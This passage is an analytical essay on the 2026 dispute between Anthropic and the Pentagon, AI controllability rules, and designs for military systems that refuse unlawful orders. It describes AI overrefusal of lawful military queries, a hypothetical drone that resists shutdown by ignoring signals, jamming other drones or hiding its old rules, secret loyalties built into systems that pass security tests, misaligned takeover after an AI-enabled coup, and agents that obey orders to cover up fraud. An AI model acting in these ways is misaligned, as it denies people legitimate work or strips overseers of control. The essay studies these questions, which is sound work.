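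This resembles Anthropic's position on paper, but the limit on weapons depends on rules that the Pentagon can largely rewrite. Its directive already lets officials approve weapons with no human in the loop. If officials loosened the directive, OpenAI's limit would loosen with it, whereas Anthropic's would have changed only if both parties agreed. In a message to staff that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken his company's place, and the layer may be worth more than he suggested, because a company that runs a model in the cloud behind its own filters can block a request. Anthropic could not do that with Claude Gov.

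The Pentagon had also chosen Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok for GenAI.mil. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work as well. Less is public about either company's terms.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. Lin suspended most of the government's measures in March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during the war with Iran.

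The final rulings came a month apart and went in opposite directions.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 procurement power | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
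| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin wrote that the government had backed away from the main argument in Michael's memorandum. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining ground was its distrust of Anthropic, which Lin attributed largely to the company's public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

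The D.C. Circuit's majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Under the 2018 act, a good motive is no defence. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", and as deciding the case "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

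Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains how the government won after abandoning its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, which PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Anthropic had since resolved these refusals. In one case that Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model.

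The refusals are evidence for the Pentagon's worry, because a commander loses just as much when software refuses a lawful task by accident as when it refuses on principle. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" would seem to cover all of the Pentagon's AI suppliers, since every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, one judge in the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits Claude's rivals too. Anthropic stood out because it had refused the contract term and, if Lin is right, because it had said so loudly.

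Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's objection that a law about "hostile foreign actors" now "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

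The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, it was unclear whether the court would take it.

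The Pentagon may meanwhile keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, though the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that its terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those prohibitions are much broader than the two exceptions in the court record, so he may have meant the company's commercial terms.

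The Pentagon has not broken with Anthropic completely. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws.

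### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June, between the D.C. Circuit's hearing and its ruling, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires the AI systems that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term.

Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". This is close to how safety researchers use the word, but it leaves out who may act and doesn't mention stopping the system, though "corrective action" presumably includes that. The reference to outcomes improves on the Pentagon's "governable" principle. A unit that uses software to propose targets would have to check what its strikes hit, not just confirm that the program was still running.

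Steerability goes further than controllability. It is the ability to change how a system works internally so that it pursues chosen objectives. If the targeting software keeps mistaking water tankers for fuel tankers, controllability lets a unit notice the pattern, reject the resulting proposals or switch the software off. Fixing the mistake requires steerability and usually means retraining the model. The memorandum doesn't specify whose objectives count, but its definition of the chain of command limits command authority to "a lawful objective".

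Jack Shanahan, who had defended the Pentagon's AI principles in 2020, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum was not "a dramatic break" and that it emphasised "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". The Electronic Privacy Information Center disagreed, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this does not address Amodei's fear of surveillance that the law permits.

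The passage on suppliers is the most direct response to Anthropic. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule covers the capability itself, a company with a remote off switch would break it even if the company had promised never to use the switch.

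The sentence is ambiguous, and lawyers may end up arguing over its meaning. If "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies only to modifying, a company can never hold the power to disable a system. If it applies to the whole list, the government could let a company keep an off switch that works only with an official's consent. The second reading would be more useful for safety, since some faults need a quick response from the people who know the model best.

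The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. A single refusal therefore shouldn't be enough to end a contract on these grounds. Agencies can end a contract "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken it, or "for convenience", which needs no fault and generally means paying for work already done. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

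The memorandum is an instruction to officials, so it binds companies only indirectly, through the contracts those officials sign. It also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so the public text may not contain all the rules.

### Three kinds of influence over a model

A developer can influence how a customer uses its model through contract terms, refusals it trains into the model, and the technical power to update or withdraw the model later. Both sides tended to conflate these. Michael's memorandum presented a disagreement over contract terms as though Anthropic could switch the model off.

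| Influence | What Anthropic had with Claude Gov | What the memorandum does | Civilian practices that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Two prohibited uses, which it could not check or enforce technically | Encourages agencies to drop them, by threatening termination | Usage policies, and cutting off customers who break them |
| Trained refusals | Whatever it had built into the model before delivery | Does not mention them | Refusing to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks |
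| Power to update or withdraw | None over a deployed model, though it could offer a replacement | Removes it, except for changes the government approves | Live blocking of misuse, patching, recall |

The contract's two restrictions were weaker than the dispute over them suggests. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so the Pentagon could have broken both without the company finding out. The restrictions also covered less than many people assume. In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He replied that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. The restriction on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, where a person approves each target.

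Hegseth's January strategy abolishes usage restrictions by requiring models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memorandum does not expressly do so, but a clause that bars a use might count as a capability to "prevent use", and few suppliers will want to risk a contract by testing that interpretation.

Trained refusals survive best, at least on the page. A refusal travels inside the model and works without any link to the company, so after delivery the developer has no further power to exercise. If testers find the refusals and officials accept the model anyway, the government has known and approved. The demand for steerability works against them, however. An agency that can retrain a model to pursue its own objectives can also train out the refusals, including those that stop the model from helping one of its own staff to build a biological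 weapon. (Whether a military model ought to refuse orders at all is a separate argument.)

The memorandum is aimed most directly at the power to update or withdraw a model, which Anthropic did not have. Claude Gov could not change by itself, and Anthropic could not update it like ordinary software. Anthropic had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested before anyone used it. The commercial version of Claude has software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a program that recorded a risk score for each prompt, could not intervene, and did not show Anthropic the scores.

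The civilian practices can continue under the memorandum, but the government must carry them out. The memorandum's definition of controllability requires someone in the Pentagon to read the risk scores, decide whether a model is too dangerous to keep, and take it off the network if it is. It is less certain that officials will do this, given the doubts about monitoring found in the GAO's survey.

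The January strategy also makes patching harder by setting a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Frequent replacement brings fixes quickly, but each new model has faults of its own, and the strategy lists testing among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate.

No rule about deployed systems can make a company supply the next one. Anthropic could have let Claude Gov run indefinitely and declined to train a successor. The memorandum's solution is to buy from several vendors, which is sensible. Using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened, would have been much harsher.

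### The case for the government

A democracy gives decisions about war to officials whom voters can remove and whom courts and legislatures can question, and Amodei was not elected. If a company's consent were necessary for military uses of its model, its directors could change American military policy by revising the company's terms of use, perhaps under pressure from investors or foreign customers. An army that buys from five vendors might also have to follow five private codes of conduct, each with its own definition of "autonomous".

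Uncertainty burdens the military even if the company never interferes. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". A staff officer who doubts whether the software will process each night's reports has to keep a second team ready to do it by hand, even if the software never blocks a request.

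This argument is very strong against remote switches and real-time approvals, but weaker against a term that both sides agreed to before the war. Governments often accept conditions from suppliers and allies. For example, countries that let American aircraft use their bases may forbid certain missions, and commanders plan around those limits. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two restrictions since March 2025 and had found no supply-chain risk in its own vetting.

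Democratic authority over the use of force also does not settle what the government may do to a company that declines to sell. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government could have accepted his offer and kept every power it claimed to be defending, without telling defence contractors to stop buying Claude for unrelated work.

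### The case for the developer

Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows things about its model that a customer can't learn from a demonstration. Language models sometimes depart from what their designers intended, and the risk grows when they act on their own. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from knowing "how these particular models behave", including their edge cases and failure modes. A developer can set limits on these grounds without claiming authority over military decisions, just as an engine maker can refuse to certify its engine above a certain altitude.

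The law also changes slowly. Congress has been debating autonomous weapons in this year's defence bill, more than ten years after the Pentagon first wrote its directive. In that time AI systems went from recognising photographs to planning their own cyberattacks. Until the law catches up, "any lawful use" may include uses that no legislator has considered. The department that wants to use the model would usually be the first to judge whether the use is lawful, often in secret.

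The engine comparison supports the exception based on reliability in combat much better than the one for surveillance. Reliability is a technical matter, and Anthropic has relevant evidence about it. The Pentagon can test Anthropic's claim, and the exception should lapse once models become reliable enough. How much surveillance a free country should allow is a political question that a software company has no special standing to decide. Anthropic may well be right that the law is out of date, but the usual remedy is to persuade Congress.

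Anthropic's knowledge was also limited, because it knew Claude but could not see the missions, and the Pentagon ran its own evaluations of each version. An outdated law might also be a reason for a company to withhold its product from everyone, including police forces and advertisers. Withholding it only from the one customer that answers to voters is harder to defend, though Anthropic could reply that only governments can arrest people based on the results.

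### A flaw found during a war

Suppose an army uses a company's model to read field reports and propose 400 targets a day, and officers approve or reject each one. Three weeks into a war, the company's researchers find a fault in the commercial version that the army's version probably shares. When a very long report describes two sites, the model sometimes attaches the coordinates of one to the description of the other, so an ammunition store can be listed at the location of a clinic.

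Suppose 20 of the 400 daily proposals come from such long reports, and the model gets one in ten of those wrong. The army receives two wrong proposals a day. The model's general test results would still look excellent, with 99.5 per cent of proposals correct. If officers catch half of the errors, they approve one strike on the wrong place each day. A replacement model takes 30 days to train and test.

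| Response | Wrong strikes from this fault in 30 days | Cost to the army |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on until the replacement arrives | 30 | None |
| Withdraw the model | 0 | Analysts must do all 400 by hand, or let targets go |
| Block only the long reports | 0 | Analysts do 20 a day by hand |

Blocking the long reports is clearly the best option, but neither side knows enough to choose it alone. The company knows which reports trigger the fault, while the army knows how many it receives, who could read them instead, and whether an ongoing missile attack makes tonight the wrong time to change anything.

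If the company has full technical control, as it does over a civilian cloud service, it could withdraw the model within an hour of finding the fault. That would be responsible in peacetime, but in this war it would deprive the army of its analysis in the middle of a battle that the company cannot see. A secret patch could be worse, because retraining may correct the coordinates but damage something else, and the army would be relying on test results for a model it no longer had. For that reason, the memorandum's ban on secret changes is good safety practice, regardless of who ought to command.

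Government control also has a weakness, because it depends on someone telling the government about faults in the model. Under the memorandum, the company cannot see the army's prompts or alter the model it uses, so it can only send a warning. The public text does not require the company to send one or the army to act on it. A company that the Pentagon has called hostile might hesitate to report a fault that could be grounds for ending its contract. Officials might also fail to act on a warning, as the US Army did with the fault that testers had found in Patriot.

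The army is even worse off if the contract has already ended. The Pentagon's March order allowed 180 days to remove Claude. If a fault were found on day 100, units would still be using a model whose maker had little reason to help, although Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. One of the memorandum's one-year exceptions could cover such a case if an agency head requested it in time.

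The army might instead be the first to notice the misplaced coordinates, since it can compare the model's proposals with photographs of the ground. It would have a good reason to keep the fault secret, because an enemy who learned of it could write long false reports and let the army intercept them. But the company may sell the same model to hospitals and ambulance services, where the same fault could send a crew to the wrong address.

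A workable rule would let the government decide when to stop a military model, because the government is responsible for the strikes and for the soldiers who depend on the model. The company would have to report serious faults within hours to a named official with the authority to restrict the model, and that official would have to record what was done and why. The rule would also need to protect suppliers from losing contracts for reporting honestly. The army would keep the previous version of the model ready and have analysts who still practise working without either version. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, and that bill could provide part of such a rule.

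The hardest case is when the company has warned the army about a fault and the army keeps using the model. The company can't switch the model off, and it can't publish the fault without telling the enemy how to exploit it. It could go to the congressional defence committees or an inspector general, who can see classified records and do not report to the officer running the war. If they also do nothing, the strikes continue, which is a real drawback of leaving the decision with the state. The company could then only choose whether to deliver the next model.

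## Proposals for systems that refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers must refuse some orders. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders escapes responsibility only if the law obliged them to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The duty to refuse is narrow, because armies generally expect soldiers to obey doubtful orders and can court-martial those who wrongly refuse.

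A machine could have a similar duty to refuse unlawful orders and still be controllable, because authorised people could correct or stop a drone that declined to carry out a particular attack. But a commander who can't make a weapon fire has lost some control over it, and people disagree about whether preventing unlawful attacks justifies that loss.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, demonstrated an early design in 2009 with US Army funding. He named his "ethical governor" after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The software governor sits between the software that proposes a strike and the hardware that carries it out. According to the survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the governor is generally credited as the first working example of ethical reasoning by a machine.

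The governor checks each proposed strike in five steps:

1. It turns sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks that the identification of the target is certain enough, using a threshold set before the mission.
3. It compares the statements with prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single match blocks the strike.
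4. It looks for a rule that requires an attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, it also blocks the strike.
5. It estimates the harm to civilians and buildings. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release point that would do the least damage. If even that is too much for a target of this importance, it tries the next weapon, and it blocks the strike when no weapons are left.

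The importance of a target ranges from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage for a target rated 1 and allows a high level only for a target rated 5. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical.

When the governor blocks a strike, it reports the rule responsible, and the operator can override the block. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would then go to military lawyers for review, which "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". Changing the stored law of war requires two-key permission.

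The demonstrations used a simulated drone armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor rejected a release point that would have damaged the hospital and chose one that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

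These tests showed that the logic ran as designed. They did not test the hardest part, identifying targets, because the simulated drone had already identified its targets with confidence. The rule protecting the apartment block was also weak. It kept the building outside the 500-foot radius of structural damage, but civilians were in danger up to 2,000 feet from the bomb, so protecting the residents depended on the separate estimate of casualties.

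### Whether a program can make legal judgements

The governor leaves out much legal judgement. For example, its cemetery rule blocks an attack on any identified target near a landmark. The law mainly protects the landmark itself, and that protection can lapse if the enemy uses the place for fighting. The rule therefore forbids some lawful attacks, a policy choice that may be a sensible margin of safety.

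Proportionality is harder to encode, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The governor avoids this problem by having someone rate the target's importance beforehand. If a convoy rated 2 turns out to be carrying the rockets that will hit a city that evening, the rating is wrong, and nothing in the five steps corrects it. The program still relies on a person's judgement about what harm is excessive, but it applies that earlier judgement to a situation the person has not seen.

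*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the governor must first tell fighters from civilians, which is very hard even for people when fighters wear no uniform. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), which considers the design from a military perspective, calls it a "bottleneck" that may prevent many legitimate attacks. Arkin intended this bottleneck to force a second opinion before a machine uses lethal force.

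He replies to the first criticism that a machine only has to behave better than human soldiers, who can turn violent under the stress of combat. He accepts that reliable identification is a major assumption, and his design holds fire when the drone is unsure. Behaving better than soldiers is a fair standard, but two simulations aren't enough to tell whether a machine meets it. The comparison also leaves out a third option, in which the same checks warn a human soldier who makes the decision.

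Designers have since added learned risk estimates to governors of this kind. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that the older designs judge only single actions or short plans. Ten strikes might each pass the five steps but together cut off a town's water.

### Law-following AI

Arkin's team had to translate law into code by hand. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes, look up cases and consult lawyers when the answer is unclear. They want AI agents, especially those with government power, to be loyal to the people they work for but to refuse illegal actions. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it serves their employer and the risk of getting caught is low enough.

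In their main military example, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election campaign uses an AI adviser to secretly order a team of military cyber agents to assassinate her opponent. The order is unlawful even if a court would hold the president immune from prosecution, because the killing would be murder and would also break the law of war's ban on targeting civilians. A human officer who obeyed would risk prison, but that threat would not deter an AI henchman, which would hesitate only because of the trouble the killing might cause the president.

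The case for law-following agents rests on four premises:

- Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, out of respect for the law or fear of punishment.
- AI agents will take over much of their work.
- Engineers can build agents that reliably follow the law.
- The law is a more legitimate limit than a developer's own values, because elected legislatures made it.

The third premise is the weakest, as O'Keefe and colleagues largely concede. They write that current alignment techniques give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will keep to any set of constraints. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that governments verify that an agent obeys the law, even when told not to, before giving it power. That is reasonable, but nobody has a test that can verify this.

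The fourth premise also has a gap, since somebody has to interpret the law. A president planning to kill a rival could first obtain a secret legal opinion that the rival is an enemy combatant. An agent that deferred to government lawyers would accept the opinion, and one that didn't would be overruling them. The law may also be bad. In an example from *Blind Refusal* (2026), a volunteer wants to take water to refugees in a desert, which a new law has made a crime, and asks how to disable the tracker on a truck. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini Thinking refuses to help. A law-following agent might well do the same.

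O'Keefe and colleagues don't call for agents to obey every law perfectly, and they leave open whether an agent may sometimes run a legal risk. They are most confident about core criminal and constitutional law, which covers the assassination order but not a proportionality judgement on which two honest lawyers disagree. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

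### The coup argument

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, raises the same worry on a larger scale. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the state. Leaders who could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to themselves would no longer need human supporters to seize power. The report also warns that developers might build secret loyalties into military robots that then pass security tests.

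This argument assumes that a coup needs many people's cooperation, that enough of them might refuse, and that AI can replace them. The second assumption is weaker than it sounds. Human soldiers are a real but unreliable safeguard, since they have carried out many coups.

The third is the weakest, at least for now. Forethought has in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. Drones also need people to arm, refuel and repair them, and those people can refuse orders too. But a plotter doesn't need to replace everyone. Recruiting 500 willing people is much easier than recruiting 50,000, and the plotter can pick the 500 for their loyalty. So the danger could grow well before armies are fully automated.

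Someone who used AI systems to stage a coup would also have to trust them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who seized power this way would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take over, because few people would be left to keep them in check.

### The case for obedience

Commanders plan around what their weapons will do, so a gun that holds fire for a reason its crew did not foresee can leave a ship as exposed as the USS Stark was with its gun in standby. Certification tests would also have to cover the weapon's legal reasoning in situations nobody has yet imagined.

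Unlawful orders are presumably rare, so even an accurate machine would often be wrong when it refused an order. Suppose it receives 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful. If it refuses nine of the ten and 1 per cent of the lawful orders, it makes nine correct refusals and about a hundred mistaken ones. If it instead refuses only flagrant cases, catching five of the ten and wrongly refusing one lawful order in 10,000, it makes five correct refusals and about one mistaken one. This is a good reason to have the machine, like the soldier, refuse only flagrantly unlawful orders, and obey doubtful ones while flagging them for review.

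A machine can also be wrong about the facts. An enemy who learns that a drone never fires near hospitals can put a red cross on an ammunition store. A commander with criminal intentions can label a school as a barracks, or divide an assassination into a dozen tasks that each look harmless. Soldiers can be fooled in the same ways, but unlike copies of one program, they differ from one another and talk among themselves. Forethought recommends that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, which would restore some of that variety.

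The last objection, as in the dispute over Anthropic's contract restrictions, is that nobody elected the machine or its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues can answer that an agent that follows the law defers to what legislators decided. This is a good answer when the order is to commit murder, but a poor one when the meaning of the law is disputed. Soldiers have no mandate to overrule their commanders either, but a court can hear their reasons and punish them if they were wrong, whereas it can't punish a drone.

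These objections are strong against a machine that assesses the legality of every order, but much weaker against one that refuses only orders no lawful commander would give.

### Refusing without resisting shutdown

A system can refuse an order without resisting shutdown, though people often treat refusal as a loss of control.

| What the commander does | A drone that only refuses | A drone that also resists |
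|---|---|---|
| Orders a strike on a crowded market | Holds fire and reports why | Holds fire |
| Switches the drone off | Stops in its safe state | Ignores or blocks the signal |
| Gives the task to another drone | Does not interfere | Jams the other drone |
| Has engineers change its rules | Accepts an authorised change | Hides a copy of the old rules |

Arkin's governor belongs in the middle column. It can only make a proposed attack less harmful or prevent it. A stop command also prevents an attack, so the two can't conflict. Engineers can send orders to fire through the legal check and let stop commands bypass it. Otherwise, the system might classify a shutdown as unlawful, for example while it was defending a hospital.

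The wording of the goal also matters in a system that plans. "Do not carry out an unlawful attack" limits only the system's own actions, so a system that is switched off complies with it. "Prevent unlawful attacks" also covers attacks by others, so a drone pursuing that goal would have a reason to stay switched on and to stop its commander from using a different drone. It would have the same incentive to resist shutdown that researchers study in the off-switch game, along with a moral justification for resisting.

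A drone that refuses unlawful orders but accepts correction can't stop a determined commander, who can switch it off and find a more obedient one or have its rules removed. But it can slow the commander down and make more people take part. Arkin's two-key rule could strengthen this effect if someone outside the chain of command, such as a judge or an inspector general, held one of the keys. People would still control the drone, but no single person could remove its refusals.

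### Developers' rules and measured refusals

AI companies' published rules for their models make a similar distinction. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models must not take illegal actions or make evading shutdown a goal. The document also uses the term "chain of command", but for the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users.

Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude may object openly, but it may not deceive, sabotage or resist shutdown. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it, so it doesn't settle how a military version would behave.

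Models don't always refuse as such rules require. The most relevant figures come from a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues, described in Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). Mavi's team gave eight models 322 prompts requesting violations of the law of war, and most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of them. Hernandez Delgado warns that the requested violations were overt and the refusals fragile. A real unlawful order would probably come with a plausible reason.

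*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether AI agents would obey a company chief executive's order to cover up fraud and violence. Over ten runs each, Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always complied, Grok-4 complied in half, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 always refused. Whether an army's AI agents would refuse a criminal order may therefore depend on which company supplies them.

Many models also refuse lawful military requests. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models on 221 queries written by US Army veterans. Outright refusals ranged from 26 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98 per cent for Nova 2 Lite. The veterans chose realistic queries that a model was likely to reject, so these rates do not represent military work in general. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds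 military models and benefits if public models look unusable.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of them. GPT-5 Mini averaged 94 per cent correct, yet it refused 95 per cent of the veterans' queries. It is evidently much better at answering questions about the rules than at recognising when a soldier's request is legitimate.

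Even a correct answer doesn't necessarily show that a model can apply the law to a particular attack. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is "not excessive" and the attackers take feasible precautions. The model doesn't have to say whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would have to decide.

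FitzGerald and colleagues also showed that an owner can remove most refusals. After they altered a military model, the share of the veterans' queries it answered rose from 3 per cent to about 70 per cent, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. This is a clear improvement for a medic or bomb-disposal officer who needs an answer. But the veterans' queries were all meant to be legitimate, so the result doesn't show whether the altered model would still refuse an order to kill prisoners.
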